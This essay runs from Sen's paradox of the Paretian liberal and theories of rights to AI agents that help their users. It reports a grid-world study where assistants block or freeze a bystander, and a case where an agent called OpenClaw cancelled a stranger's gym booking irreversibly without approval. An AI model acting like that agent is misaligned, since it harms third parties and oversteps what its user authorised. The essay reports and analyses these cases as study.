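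The proof belongs to social choice theory, which studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one collective decision. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the common complaint that majority voting can override personal choices, such as someone's wish to have pink walls when most of the community would prefer white. He found that no rule that always respects unanimous preferences can also guarantee even two people one protected choice each.

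### One copy of a book

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two men, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

- a: Prude reads the book.
- b: Lewd reads the book.
- c: Nobody reads it.

Prude thinks the book is filthy and would prefer that nobody read it (c). If somebody must, he would rather read it himself (a) than let it corrupt Lewd (b), so he ranks the outcomes c, a, b. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more. He thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it, so he ranks the outcomes a, b, c.

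Outcomes a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book. A liberal leaves that to Prude, who prefers c, so society should rank c above a. Outcomes b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it, and Lewd prefers b, so society should rank b above c. Both men prefer a to b, so a society that follows unanimous preferences should rank a above b.

The three rankings form a cycle: a is above b, b is above c, and c is above a. Whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher. Choosing a makes Prude read a book he doesn't want to read, and choosing c stops Lewd from reading it when he wants to. Choosing b respects both men's rights, but both prefer a.

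The theorem says that this can happen under any method of ranking outcomes that meets three conditions:

1. The method works whatever preferences people have, including preferences about each other's lives.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
3. At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that they decide between. Whichever of the two they prefer, society ranks it higher.

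No method can meet all three conditions and always leave society with a best outcome. The third condition, which Sen called minimal liberalism, requires very little. A society would meet it if two people could choose their own sleeping positions, even if nobody had any other rights.

In the book example, both men's rights involve outcome c, but the proof doesn't need this overlap. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) gives a case with four outcomes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Person A decides between X and Y, and ranks the outcomes W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. Person B decides between Z and W, and ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z. The social ranking must therefore put W above X, X above Y, Y above Z and Z above W, which is another cycle.

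Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that Sen's example has only one copy of the book, so somebody has to decide who gets it, which looks more like a planner's job than a private choice. But the same conflict arises when people control only what is theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob are neighbours who detest each other. Alice would rather have a blue house than a red one, and Bob would rather have a green house than a yellow one. Each cares even more about the other having to live with the colour that the other hates, which is red for Alice and yellow for Bob. If both paint as they like, Alice's house will be blue and Bob's green, even though both would have preferred Alice's to be red and Bob's yellow.

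### The conformist and the nonconformist

Sen's proof relies on unanimity, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights a little more extensive than Sen's can conflict with one another even without that principle. A liberal who gives up unanimity to keep the rights may therefore still face a conflict.

Suppose a conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. Each has the right to choose their own shirt, whatever the other is wearing. The conformist wants the two of them to wear the same color, and the nonconformist wants them to wear different colors.

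| Conformist wears | Nonconformist wears | Who wants to change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Nonconformist | White and blue |
| White | Blue | Conformist | Blue and blue |
| Blue | Blue | Nonconformist | Blue and white |
| Blue | White | Conformist | White and white |

Each person changes only their own shirt, yet four changes bring them back to where they started. If society lets each person decide between outcomes that differ only in that person's shirt, its ranking forms a cycle, even without any appeal to unanimity. This happens because what each person wants to wear depends on what the other is wearing. If the conformist preferred white whatever the other wore, the nonconformist would choose blue and neither would want to change again.

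They could each choose at random, with the odds set so that neither could do better on average by choosing differently. But once they saw each other, one of them would still want to change.

People usually give up such a chase because changing is a nuisance, but agents would make changing much easier. If one restaurant's agent copied a rival's menu every morning, and the rival's agent changed that menu every afternoon, the owners wouldn't have to do anything, but neither would have the menu they wanted for more than half a day at a time.

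### Limiting meddlesome preferences

Sen concluded that liberty may depend less on rules for collective decisions than on "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choices". In 1976 he turned this idea into a formal solution, which *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes. In this solution, a liberal individual asks society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with what other people want in their own protected spheres.

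This would solve the problem of the book. Prude's right puts c above a, and Lewd's puts b above c, which together imply that b is above a. Both men prefer a to b, but if either is a liberal individual, he keeps that preference without asking society to count it. Unanimity then no longer puts a above b, so the cycle disappears and Lewd reads the book.

A developer could build similar restraint into personal agents. Prude's agent would help him avoid the book but wouldn't help him keep it from Lewd. But it is hard to say which preferences are meddlesome. Farmers may think an animal-rights campaigner who wants them to stop caging hens is interfering in their business. The campaigner would answer that the hens' suffering was never the farmers' private affair. A developer that told its agents not to help with such campaigns would be siding with the farmers.

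In 1971, Hillinger and Lapham addressed the conflict by limiting liberalism instead of people's preferences. They argued that when one person's choice affects another's welfare, there is no general presumption in favour of leaving the choice to the individual. Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply* (1971), called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would protect people's actions only when nobody objected to them. Liberals are typically needed when someone wants to read a book or wear a dress and others, perhaps everybody else, think they shouldn't. Sen is surely right, and an AI agent that stopped whenever anybody objected to what its user was doing would give its user very little power.

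Relying on other people's restraint has a further weakness. According to the republican tradition in political philosophy, people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will, not even someone too kind to do so. Christian List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that freedom in this sense faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that republicans cannot easily resolve it by restricting people's preferences. If Lewd can read what he likes only because Prude happens to be tolerant, he depends on Prude staying tolerant. The fear of concentrated power reflects much the same concern about dependence.

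### Rights as permitted moves

Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed what a right is. For Sen, a person with a right over two outcomes determines which of them society ranks higher. In Nozick's view, people first fix some features of the world by exercising their rights. Society then chooses among the remaining possibilities, "if there are any choices left to make". If a woman has the right to live in either New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, society should not rank outcomes in which she lives in New York.

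On Nozick's account, Prude declines the book, which removes a, and Lewd picks it up, which removes c. Only b remains, so society has nothing to rank. This suits the empowerment reading very well, because people act and nobody has to compare whole societies. But Lewd gets the book even though both men would rather Prude had it. Nozick avoids the cycle by giving up the guarantee that society will follow unanimous preferences, so Sen's theorem still holds.

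Nozick also assumes that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise their rights as they choose at the same time. If Prude and Lewd both wanted the only copy of the book, their rights to read it would conflict unless the rules already determined who owned it. Dowding and van Hees (2003) examine three formal approaches to rights in *The Construction of Rights* and doubt that rights are co-possible.

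Other theorists turned Nozick's idea into a theory of rights as permitted moves in a game. They use game forms, which specify the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not what the players want. *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) sets out Peter Gärdenfors's 1981 version, in which a group has a right if it is entitled to ensure that the final outcome falls within a certain set. The conformist, for example, can ensure that the outcome is one of the two in which they wear white, but cannot choose which.

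Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right. Their counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu retell, also involves two people with white and blue shirts, and it fits the conformist and the nonconformist if each has a full ranking of the four outcomes:

| Rank | Conformist | Nonconformist |
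|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both in white | Conformist in white, nonconformist in blue |
| 2 | Both in blue | Conformist in blue, nonconformist in white |
| 3 | Conformist in white, nonconformist in blue | Both in white |
| 4 | Conformist in blue, nonconformist in white | Both in blue |

The conformist and the nonconformist choose their shirts at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants. Both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad, which for both is white. The nonconformist would rather have worn blue beside the conformist's white. By Sen's definition, society has violated the nonconformist's right, yet nobody stopped either person from wearing anything. This seems a good reason to prefer the game form as a description of the right to choose one's clothes.

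If both people were bold instead and picked the shirt with the best possible result, the conformist would wear white and the nonconformist blue. The nonconformist would then get their first choice instead of their third, and the conformist would get their third instead of their first, even though neither's preferences had changed. Similarly, if two people used personal agents, how cautious the agents were might decide which user did better, even if both agents understood perfectly what their users wanted.

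But game forms do not remove the conflict between rights and unanimity. Alice and Bob each have full control over their own paint, and each prefers their favourite colour whatever the other does, so they still end up with blue and green houses even though both would prefer red and yellow. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, work out when such conflicts arise under several definitions of equilibrium. Gotoh and colleagues note that the theorists who proposed game forms wanted a better account of rights and did not claim to have eliminated the paradox.

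A list of permitted moves also leaves out people's reasons for making them. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employee who has the right to practise any religion. Her employer may dismiss her, but not for being a Muslim. The dismissal is the same move whatever the reason, so a game form that ignores motives must either forbid any dismissal or fail to protect her. If the employer's agent found another reason to put in the dismissal letter, the employer would appear to have made only permitted moves.

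### Waiving rights and making contracts

Gibbard tried to keep unanimity by weakening rights. *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) quotes him as writing that a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". Roughly, a person waives a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to an outcome no better for that person than the one the right was meant to avoid.

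Prude has the right to refuse the book, but if he does, Lewd will read it, which Prude thinks is worse than reading it himself. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Prude's right as waived. Lewd keeps his right because he uses it to avoid c, his worst outcome. Society can now rank the outcomes in the order a, b, c without a cycle, and Prude reads the book. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's claim as consistent with the other conditions of Sen's theorem.

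The rule infers the waiver from Prude's preferences without asking him, but he might refuse the book on principle and accept that what Lewd does next is up to Lewd. An agent that waived its user's rights whenever the calculation favoured doing so would be paternalistic.

An actual contract would meet this objection. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, finds nothing illiberal in this result because it is consistent with everyone's freedom to choose and make contracts. That seems right, provided both men really agree.

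But they might not keep their promises. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it closed, and Lewd would find it hard to tell whether Prude was reading or just turning the pages. Someone would have to watch Prude read and, if he changed his mind, force him to continue, which his right was supposed to prevent. Alice and Bob could check each other's houses more easily, but each would be tempted to repaint. Agents that bargained for their users might make such deals easier to arrange and monitor, but the monitoring would still intrude on private life.

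Some contracts also give away more than a single choice. McQuillin and Sugden, adapting a passage by the economist Friedrich Hayek, imagine a mine owner who will hire a worker only if the worker attends a particular church. They compare two systems of rights. In one, a worker who signs such a contract can stop attending only if the owner agrees. In the other, workers decide for themselves whether to go to church, whether or not they have a job.

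The two systems are indistinguishable under an account of rights like Gärdenfors's. In both, the worker can stay unemployed and go to church or not, the owner can refuse to hire, and together they can bring about any combination of work and worship. The systems differ only in what the worker may do after signing. Someone choosing between them would care about this a great deal, especially in a town with one employer.

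There may be reasons to forbid a contract even if both sides want it. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, looks for general rules about when forbidding a contract is justified, and tries to derive them from people's welfare alone. One possible reason is the effect on other workers. If every mine owner could demand church attendance, a miner who objected might be unable to find work, even though each contract, considered separately, made both parties better off.

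### What the theorem means for a promise to empower everyone

Sen's theorem doesn't show that it is impossible or unwise to give everyone a capable agent. If Prude and Lewd each control their own reading, there is a definite outcome, in which Lewd reads the book. A liberal can accept this outcome and say that neither man's wishes about the other's reading should count for much.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that people who are free to run their own lives will never end up with something they all like less than an available alternative. Altman comes close to promising this when he writes that society as a whole will benefit if everyone can pursue their dreams. That may well be true on average, but better agents could not guarantee it, because the conflict comes from what people want, not from their means of getting it.

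The conflict Sen proved may be rare in practice, because it requires everyone to prefer one outcome to another, and eight billion people seldom all share a preference. But most of them don't care what colour Alice and Bob paint their houses. If society should also follow a preference that some people have and nobody opposes, two spiteful neighbours are enough to cause the conflict.

The larger problem for the empowerment reading is deciding what each person gets to control. Nozick's account and the game forms both take this as settled. Sen objected in 1992 that we "must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", as Gotoh and colleagues quote him, because so much depends on which moves count as permitted. The answer is obvious for shirts and sleeping positions, but not for many other things. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker sharing a public space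 with no convention about smoking. Someone has to decide between a right to smoke and a right to clean air. Letting each person control their own actions isn't neutral, because it would let the smoker smoke whether or not the non-smoker agreed.

The economist M. J. Farrell suggested in 1976 that society should not rank outcomes that differ only in someone's private affairs. But he admitted that how much to leave to individuals was likely to remain "a major political issue". Gotoh and colleagues treat the assignment of rights as a collective decision, in which people rank outcomes together with the rules that produce them. They identify conditions under which a society could make that decision consistently.

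The empowerment reading therefore doesn't need a complete ranking of possible societies, but somebody still has to decide which choices belong to whom. A company that sets rules for what its agents will help with makes part of that decision for both its users and bystanders.

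## An assistant that helps one person and hinders another

Prude and Lewd got in each other's way because each cared what the other read, but people can also get in each other's way without caring what anyone else does. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a manager's AI scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet, although the manager wishes them no harm and the assistant has no information about their plans.

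To measure how much power bystanders lose in this way, Yang and colleagues used a quantity from information theory that represents how much power a person has, regardless of what that person wants.

### Power in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much a person's actions determine which future states come about. They called it empowerment, but "measured empowerment" is a safer name because the quantity is much narrower than the political idea. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani count only the influence that the person can also perceive.

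If A is what a person does and S is the state that follows, the mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is how uncertain an observer is about the outcome before the person acts, and H(S | A) is how uncertain the observer still is after learning what the person did. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to step north, south, east or west, and each step leads to a different cell. The four outcomes are equally likely, so H(S) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and her score is also 2 bits because her choice completely determines the outcome. If somebody blocks a door, so that two of her actions lead to one cell and the other two to another, only two equally likely outcomes remain and her score falls to 1 bit. If a crowd carries her to one of the four cells at random whatever she does, her score is 0,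 even though she may still end up in any of them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N equally likely states yields log₂ N bits.

The score has two versions. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Klyubin and colleagues used the channel capacity, which is the highest score that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Yang and colleagues base their score on how the person actually behaves. A woman who could go in any of four directions but always goes north would score 2 bits on the first definition and 0 on the second. In practice the difference is smaller, because Yang and colleagues' program samples each action equally often when it estimates the score.

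The score is an attractive goal for an AI assistant. An assistant usually has to work out what its user wants, and it may guess wrong. One that maximises the user's measured empowerment doesn't need to guess, because it can increase what the user is able to do and let the user choose what to aim for. Yang and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) as earlier researchers who built assistants on this principle. The principle is close to a mathematical version of the empowerment reading, since no one else, including the assistant, has to decide what is good for the user.

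But the score counts options regardless of what they are worth. A choice among four identical corridors gives as many bits as a choice among four careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes the same difficulty in measuring a person's overall freedom. Philosophers have to decide what counts as a separate option and whether important options should count for more. If they should, somebody has to judge which options are important, and the score was attractive because it didn't require that judgment.

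### A bystander on the grid

Earlier work of this kind mostly involved one assistant and one user. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. All three are simulated figures on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal cell by the shortest path, score a point when they arrive, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Neither can walk through a box. The layouts are random, but the program that generates them puts boxes next to the user at the start, so the assistant usually has something to do.

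Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's measured empowerment, while the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received any reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander. The researchers gave the assistants four levels of capability and tested each level on 100 layouts. They compared the bystander's measured empowerment with its level beside an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander's measured empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with the random one.

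| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two assistants in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the last two are not. The assistants in each row had the same abilities and faced the same layouts, so the difference came from what the researchers trained them to do.

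Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why the layout alone doesn't determine whether the bystander loses power. Some of an assistant's actions increase the user's power and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the random one, and the bystander's losses from them exceed any gains from everything else the assistant does differently, the bystander ends up with less power. For example, if the assistant takes ten extra actions of this kind, each reduces the bystander's power by at least 0.3 bits, and the bystander gains at most 2 bits in other ways, then the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often assistants will behave like this. But it implies that narrow corridors don't harm the bystander if the assistant doesn't tend to block them.

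### Blocking, neglecting and freezing

Yang and colleagues looked at the layouts where bystanders lost the most power to see how it happened. Assistants that had to move around the grid tended to get in the way. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to reach it. Another, which could also pull, arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it, though it learned to do this in only some training runs.

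An assistant that could move any box from anywhere harmed the bystander by neglect. The bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The assistant that inferred goals did more of this harm than the one that maximised empowerment, which had some reason to open up the corner because the user might go there later.

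The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that freezing removed this noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander, because its calculation of the user's future options already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This benefited the bystander, but it resulted from how the researchers calculated the score, not from any concern for bystanders.

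These cases help explain why more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An assistant that can move boxes from a distance has more ways to help the user and doesn't have to stand in anyone's path, which may be why the figure for empowerment-maximising assistants fell from 56% to 31%. The power to freeze people did harm mainly when the assistant had a use for it. In the two most capable conditions, the assistant that kept its user's options open did less damage to other people than the one that pursued the user's particular goal, which is mildly encouraging for the empowerment reading.

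The choice of baseline makes the neglect look worse than it was. Yang and colleagues treat the random assistant as equivalent to no assistance, but an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander. With no assistant, the bystander would have stayed in the corner. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which a snowdrift traps a man in his house and a neighbour who could easily clear it does nothing. Some philosophers think this makes the man unfree, at least if the neighbour is responsible for helping, while others think that only actions can take away a person's freedom. The baseline may also make some assistants look better than they were. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which may partly explain why the figure of 27% is so low.

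### Counting the bystander's power too

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's measured empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which a figure had to pick up a key before entering its goal. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's power in 106 of them. That rate is much higher than in the main experiment, so the percentages depend heavily on the kind of layout.

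In 52% of those 106 layouts, the assistant that counted both people increased the bystander's power, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored fewer. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only some of the benefit of having an assistant.

Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, but they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. Suppose closing a passage would give the user 0.5 bits and take 0.8 bits from the bystander. An assistant that weighted them equally would leave the passage open, but one that gave the bystander half the user's weight would close it. The difficulty grows with the number of bystanders. If 20 colleagues would each lose 0.03 bits, their combined loss would be 0.6 bits, and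 an assistant that weighted everyone equally would put them ahead of the person who bought it. The assistant would also need to know what each of the 20 was able to do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic.

Somebody has to choose how much weight an agent gives to people other than its user, and that choice amounts to a judgment about how much those people matter. The drawback of leaving it to customers is that each would do best with an agent that gave strangers no weight, while hoping to be given a lot of weight by everyone else's agent.

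The percentages are weak evidence about real offices or streets. The simulated bystander never learns from being blocked, and can't complain or ask the assistant to move. The score covers only the next three steps, and the program that estimates it treats everyone, including the assistant, as moving at random after the first step, so it misses slower losses. The assistants also learned only from this one task, whereas an agent built on a language model has been trained on text that covers manners, such as not standing in doorways.

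### An agent and a gym's waiting list

Even so, an agent of the second kind did something similar in Australia. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes an ABC News report about a man named Andrew, who had asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book them weeks earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it could cancel other customers' reservations and had tested this on the person in first place. That person lost their place, and Andrew moved up to third.

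The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice about the case on August 11. It said that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). Andrew had asked a question, and the agent experimented on a stranger to answer it. This case is closest to the freezing on the grid, because the agent acted directly on the other person instead of just getting in the way.

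Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had nothing to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation. People probably rarely abused this because few knew about it, but an agent can look for such gaps whenever its owner wants a booking. ASD advises people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other users may be involved. It also tells organisations to scan their software for weaknesses and to authenticate users properly. Better software is more dependable than owner approval, since some owners would happily approve cancelling someone else's reservation.

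### Whether freedom can grow

A place in a queue is a positional good, so Andrew couldn't move up unless somebody else lost out. The philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks all freedom works like this. His *Essay on Rights* holds that a person is unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible. Steiner counts each freedom as the freedom to perform a particular act, with particular things at a particular time, and thinks no two people can have the same freedom. The tennis players Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they could not both have been free to win.

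Steiner argues that being able to fetch a can of beer from a refrigerator doesn't make people today freer than the ancient Athenians, because they are also unfree to take all the beer in their neighbours' refrigerators. New goods bring new prohibitions, so he concludes that there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty", and calls this the Law of Conservation of Liberty. If he is right, giving everybody a personal agent could change who is free to do what, but it couldn't make humanity as a whole freer.

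G. A. Cohen makes a more modest claim in *Freedom and Money*, that a distribution of property is a distribution of rights to interfere with other people. He describes a woman who can't afford the train fare to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk onto the train, but the staff will stop her or throw her off. Cohen argues that she lacks freedom, even if freedom just means that nobody interferes, whereas many philosophers would say that she is free to travel and merely lacks the means. Similarly, the farmer's landlord can stop him from digging a well, however good his AI assistant's advice about wells, so part of the gap between his access and his effective power is a lack of freedom. Cohen thinks that every form of society gives people some freedoms and denies them others, but he doesn't claim that the total is always the same.

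There are good reasons to doubt that the total amount of freedom is fixed. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a critical review, points out that Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede their match, even if they could not both concede, because neither meant to and so neither prevented the other. In the same way, several people can all be free to take an empty seat on a bus as long as no one is about to sit in it. This seems right, and it implies that an agent can reduce total freedom as well as redistribute it. If five colleagues are all free to use an empty meeting room, and one colleague's agent books it every afternoon just in case, four people lose an option and the fifth gains very little.

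Total measured empowerment can also rise. If the assistant on the grid moved the box away from the corner, the bystander would gain power without the user necessarily losing any. A second door in a shared wall might give everyone who uses the building more options.

The economic version of this reply is that people can produce more of what they want. In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, Freiman, who is defending capitalism, discusses another of Cohen's examples: a department store will stop a woman if she leaves with a sweater she hasn't paid for. Freiman answers that a queue or a lottery for sweaters would need enforcement too, since somebody would have to stop people from jumping the queue. Selling sweaters for money at least encourages firms to make more of them and to compete on price. The average American household spent 14% of its income on clothing in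 1900 and 3% in 2018, so far more people can now leave the shop with a sweater without being stopped.

A new sweater frees its owner to wear it but, as Steiner could insist, leaves everyone else unfree to take it. The total amount of freedom stays fixed only if these two freedoms count equally, and someone who has a warm sweater hardly misses the freedom to take a neighbour's. *Mr. Morgan's Yacht*, an essay on Cohen's view of property, warns that a conception of liberty without moral content may fail to explain why liberty matters. A score in bits also lacks moral content, so it may fail in the same way.

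The abolition of slavery in the United States shows that the total amount of freedom may matter little. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that abolition freed about 12% of the population but also took away freedoms that slave-owners had enjoyed, so it is surprisingly hard to prove that the total increased. We can know that abolition was right without doing that calculation. The distribution of freedoms is what matters, and a promise to increase everyone's power on average doesn't specify it.

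How much personal agents add to the total benefit will depend partly on what their users ask for. Andrew's agent worked only on moving him up the waiting list. If the gym's owner had had an agent that noticed the long waiting lists and suggested a second class, Andrew and the stranger could both have had a place.

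## Personal agents that bargain with one another

Andrew could have got into his gym class without wronging anyone if his agent had paid the person in first place to swap with him. Together, the two people would have lost nothing. People rarely make such offers because finding the other person, agreeing on a price and making sure both sides keep their word is more trouble than a gym class is worth.

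Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could remove most of that trouble. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he imagines that everyone has a personal agent that can make deals with millions of other agents based on what its owner cares about. If a child on your street had asthma, the family's agent would quote diesel lorries a price to drive past, and each lorry's agent would work out whether paying was cheaper than a detour. If a neighbour went into labour, everyone's agents would lower their prices to clear a route to the hospital. This is the most hopeful answer to the problem of conflicting ends, because people would settle their disputes themselves and no official would have to decide whose wishes mattered more.

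### Music worth $100 and quiet worth $60

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* credits him with pioneering the view that private bargaining over side effects might be preferable to government intervention.

Suppose an evening of practice is worth $100 to a trumpeter, and an evening of quiet is worth $60 to her neighbour. If she has the right to play, she will, since the neighbour would pay at most $60 to stop her. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, she can buy permission to play for any price between $60 and $100, and both will be better off. The $40 difference is the surplus they divide. But if making the deal costs them more than $40 in time and legal fees, they won't make it, and she won't play. Krier expects agents to reduce that cost to almost nothing.

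| Who has the right | What happens | Trumpeter's gain | Neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trumpeter | Music, with no payment | $100 | $0 |
| Neighbour, who bargains badly | Music for $65 | $35 | $65 |
| Neighbour, who bargains well | Music for $95 | $5 | $95 |
| Neighbour, but a deal costs too much to arrange | Quiet | $0 | $60 |

Cheap bargaining prevents the outcome in the last row, where $40 is wasted, but it doesn't determine who gains. The right to quiet is worth at least $60 to the neighbour, and who gets the remaining $40 depends on bargaining skill.

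Krier writes that bargaining works whichever way society assigns the starting right, but that the assignment changes "who ends up richer", which makes it a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics. Society therefore still has to decide which choices belong to whom, the question that Sen's paradox left open, but agents make the answer easier to renegotiate.

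Wealth can also affect whether the music plays. If the trumpeter has only $50 to spare, she can't buy permission to play, even though she would have refused $60 to stop if the right had been hers. Krier describes a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash now. He also points out that people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and he leaves open whether agents should correct this tendency. An agent that corrected it would overrule its user about what the right was worth.

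### More than two parties

In one of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner on the street to agree, so any of them could hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. He thinks the homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and couldn't increase their own payment.

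But if the common payment has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, that owner can raise it by overstating their price. Suppose nine owners would accept $5,000 and the tenth would accept $8,000. If the tenth claims $9,000 and the developer still agrees, all ten receive $9,000. Krier's other safeguard is a tax on whatever price an owner claims, which would make bluffing expensive but would also fall on a pensioner who claims a high price because they truly couldn't bear to lose the view.

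With three or more parties, a bargain may never settle. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts an argument that any deal among some of the parties can be unstable because someone else can always offer a better one. Suppose a developer will pay $90 for the consent of any two out of three neighbours. The first two agree to take $45 each. The third then offers to replace the second, taking $40 and leaving the first $50. The second, now left out, can make the third a better offer. Faster agents would only repeat this cycle more quickly, unless they had a rule for when to stop. Coase knew of such examples and said they had not changed his views.

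Negotiating at no cost doesn't help if each party would rather stay out of the agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for one another's products. The firms would all be better off if they all held back, but each does best by automating while the others hold back, so they wouldn't keep an agreement to hold back even if it cost nothing to negotiate. Bargaining can also fail between just two parties. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that transaction costs can be high even when there are few parties and nothing prevents them from talking.

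Still, agents seem to find deals that people miss. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that either suggested moves, commented on the player's own ideas or acted for the player. The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own in all three arrangements. But groups gained significantly only when players could let the AI act, because otherwise they often changed or ignored its advice. Only 19% liked that arrangement best, while 44% preferred the AI that suggested moves. Krier's bargains might therefore require people to give up more control than they want to.

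The gains are also less certain when the parties are in different positions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents negotiating their own contracts performed poorly in asymmetric settings. Most real disputes, like the one between the trumpeter and her neighbour, are asymmetric.

### Project Deal

Even when two agents reach a deal, their users depend on how well they bargained. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real belongings that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of the 69 employees who volunteered received a $100 budget. In an interview of less than ten minutes, they told Anthropic's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy and how it should bargain. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them. One agent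 bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned of this difference only after answering a survey. In one of the all-Opus markets, the deals were real and people exchanged the goods afterward. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

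The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus agent earned its seller $2.68 more than a Haiku agent, and saved its buyer $2.45. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical sale. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

If both sides upgraded, the two effects would almost cancel, leaving the seller 23 cents better off. A better agent is therefore largely a positional good as far as price is concerned. It could still benefit everyone by finding deals that a worse agent would miss, but the evidence for that is weaker. Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users, but the items they offered were only about seven percentage points more likely to sell, and that difference was not statistically significant.

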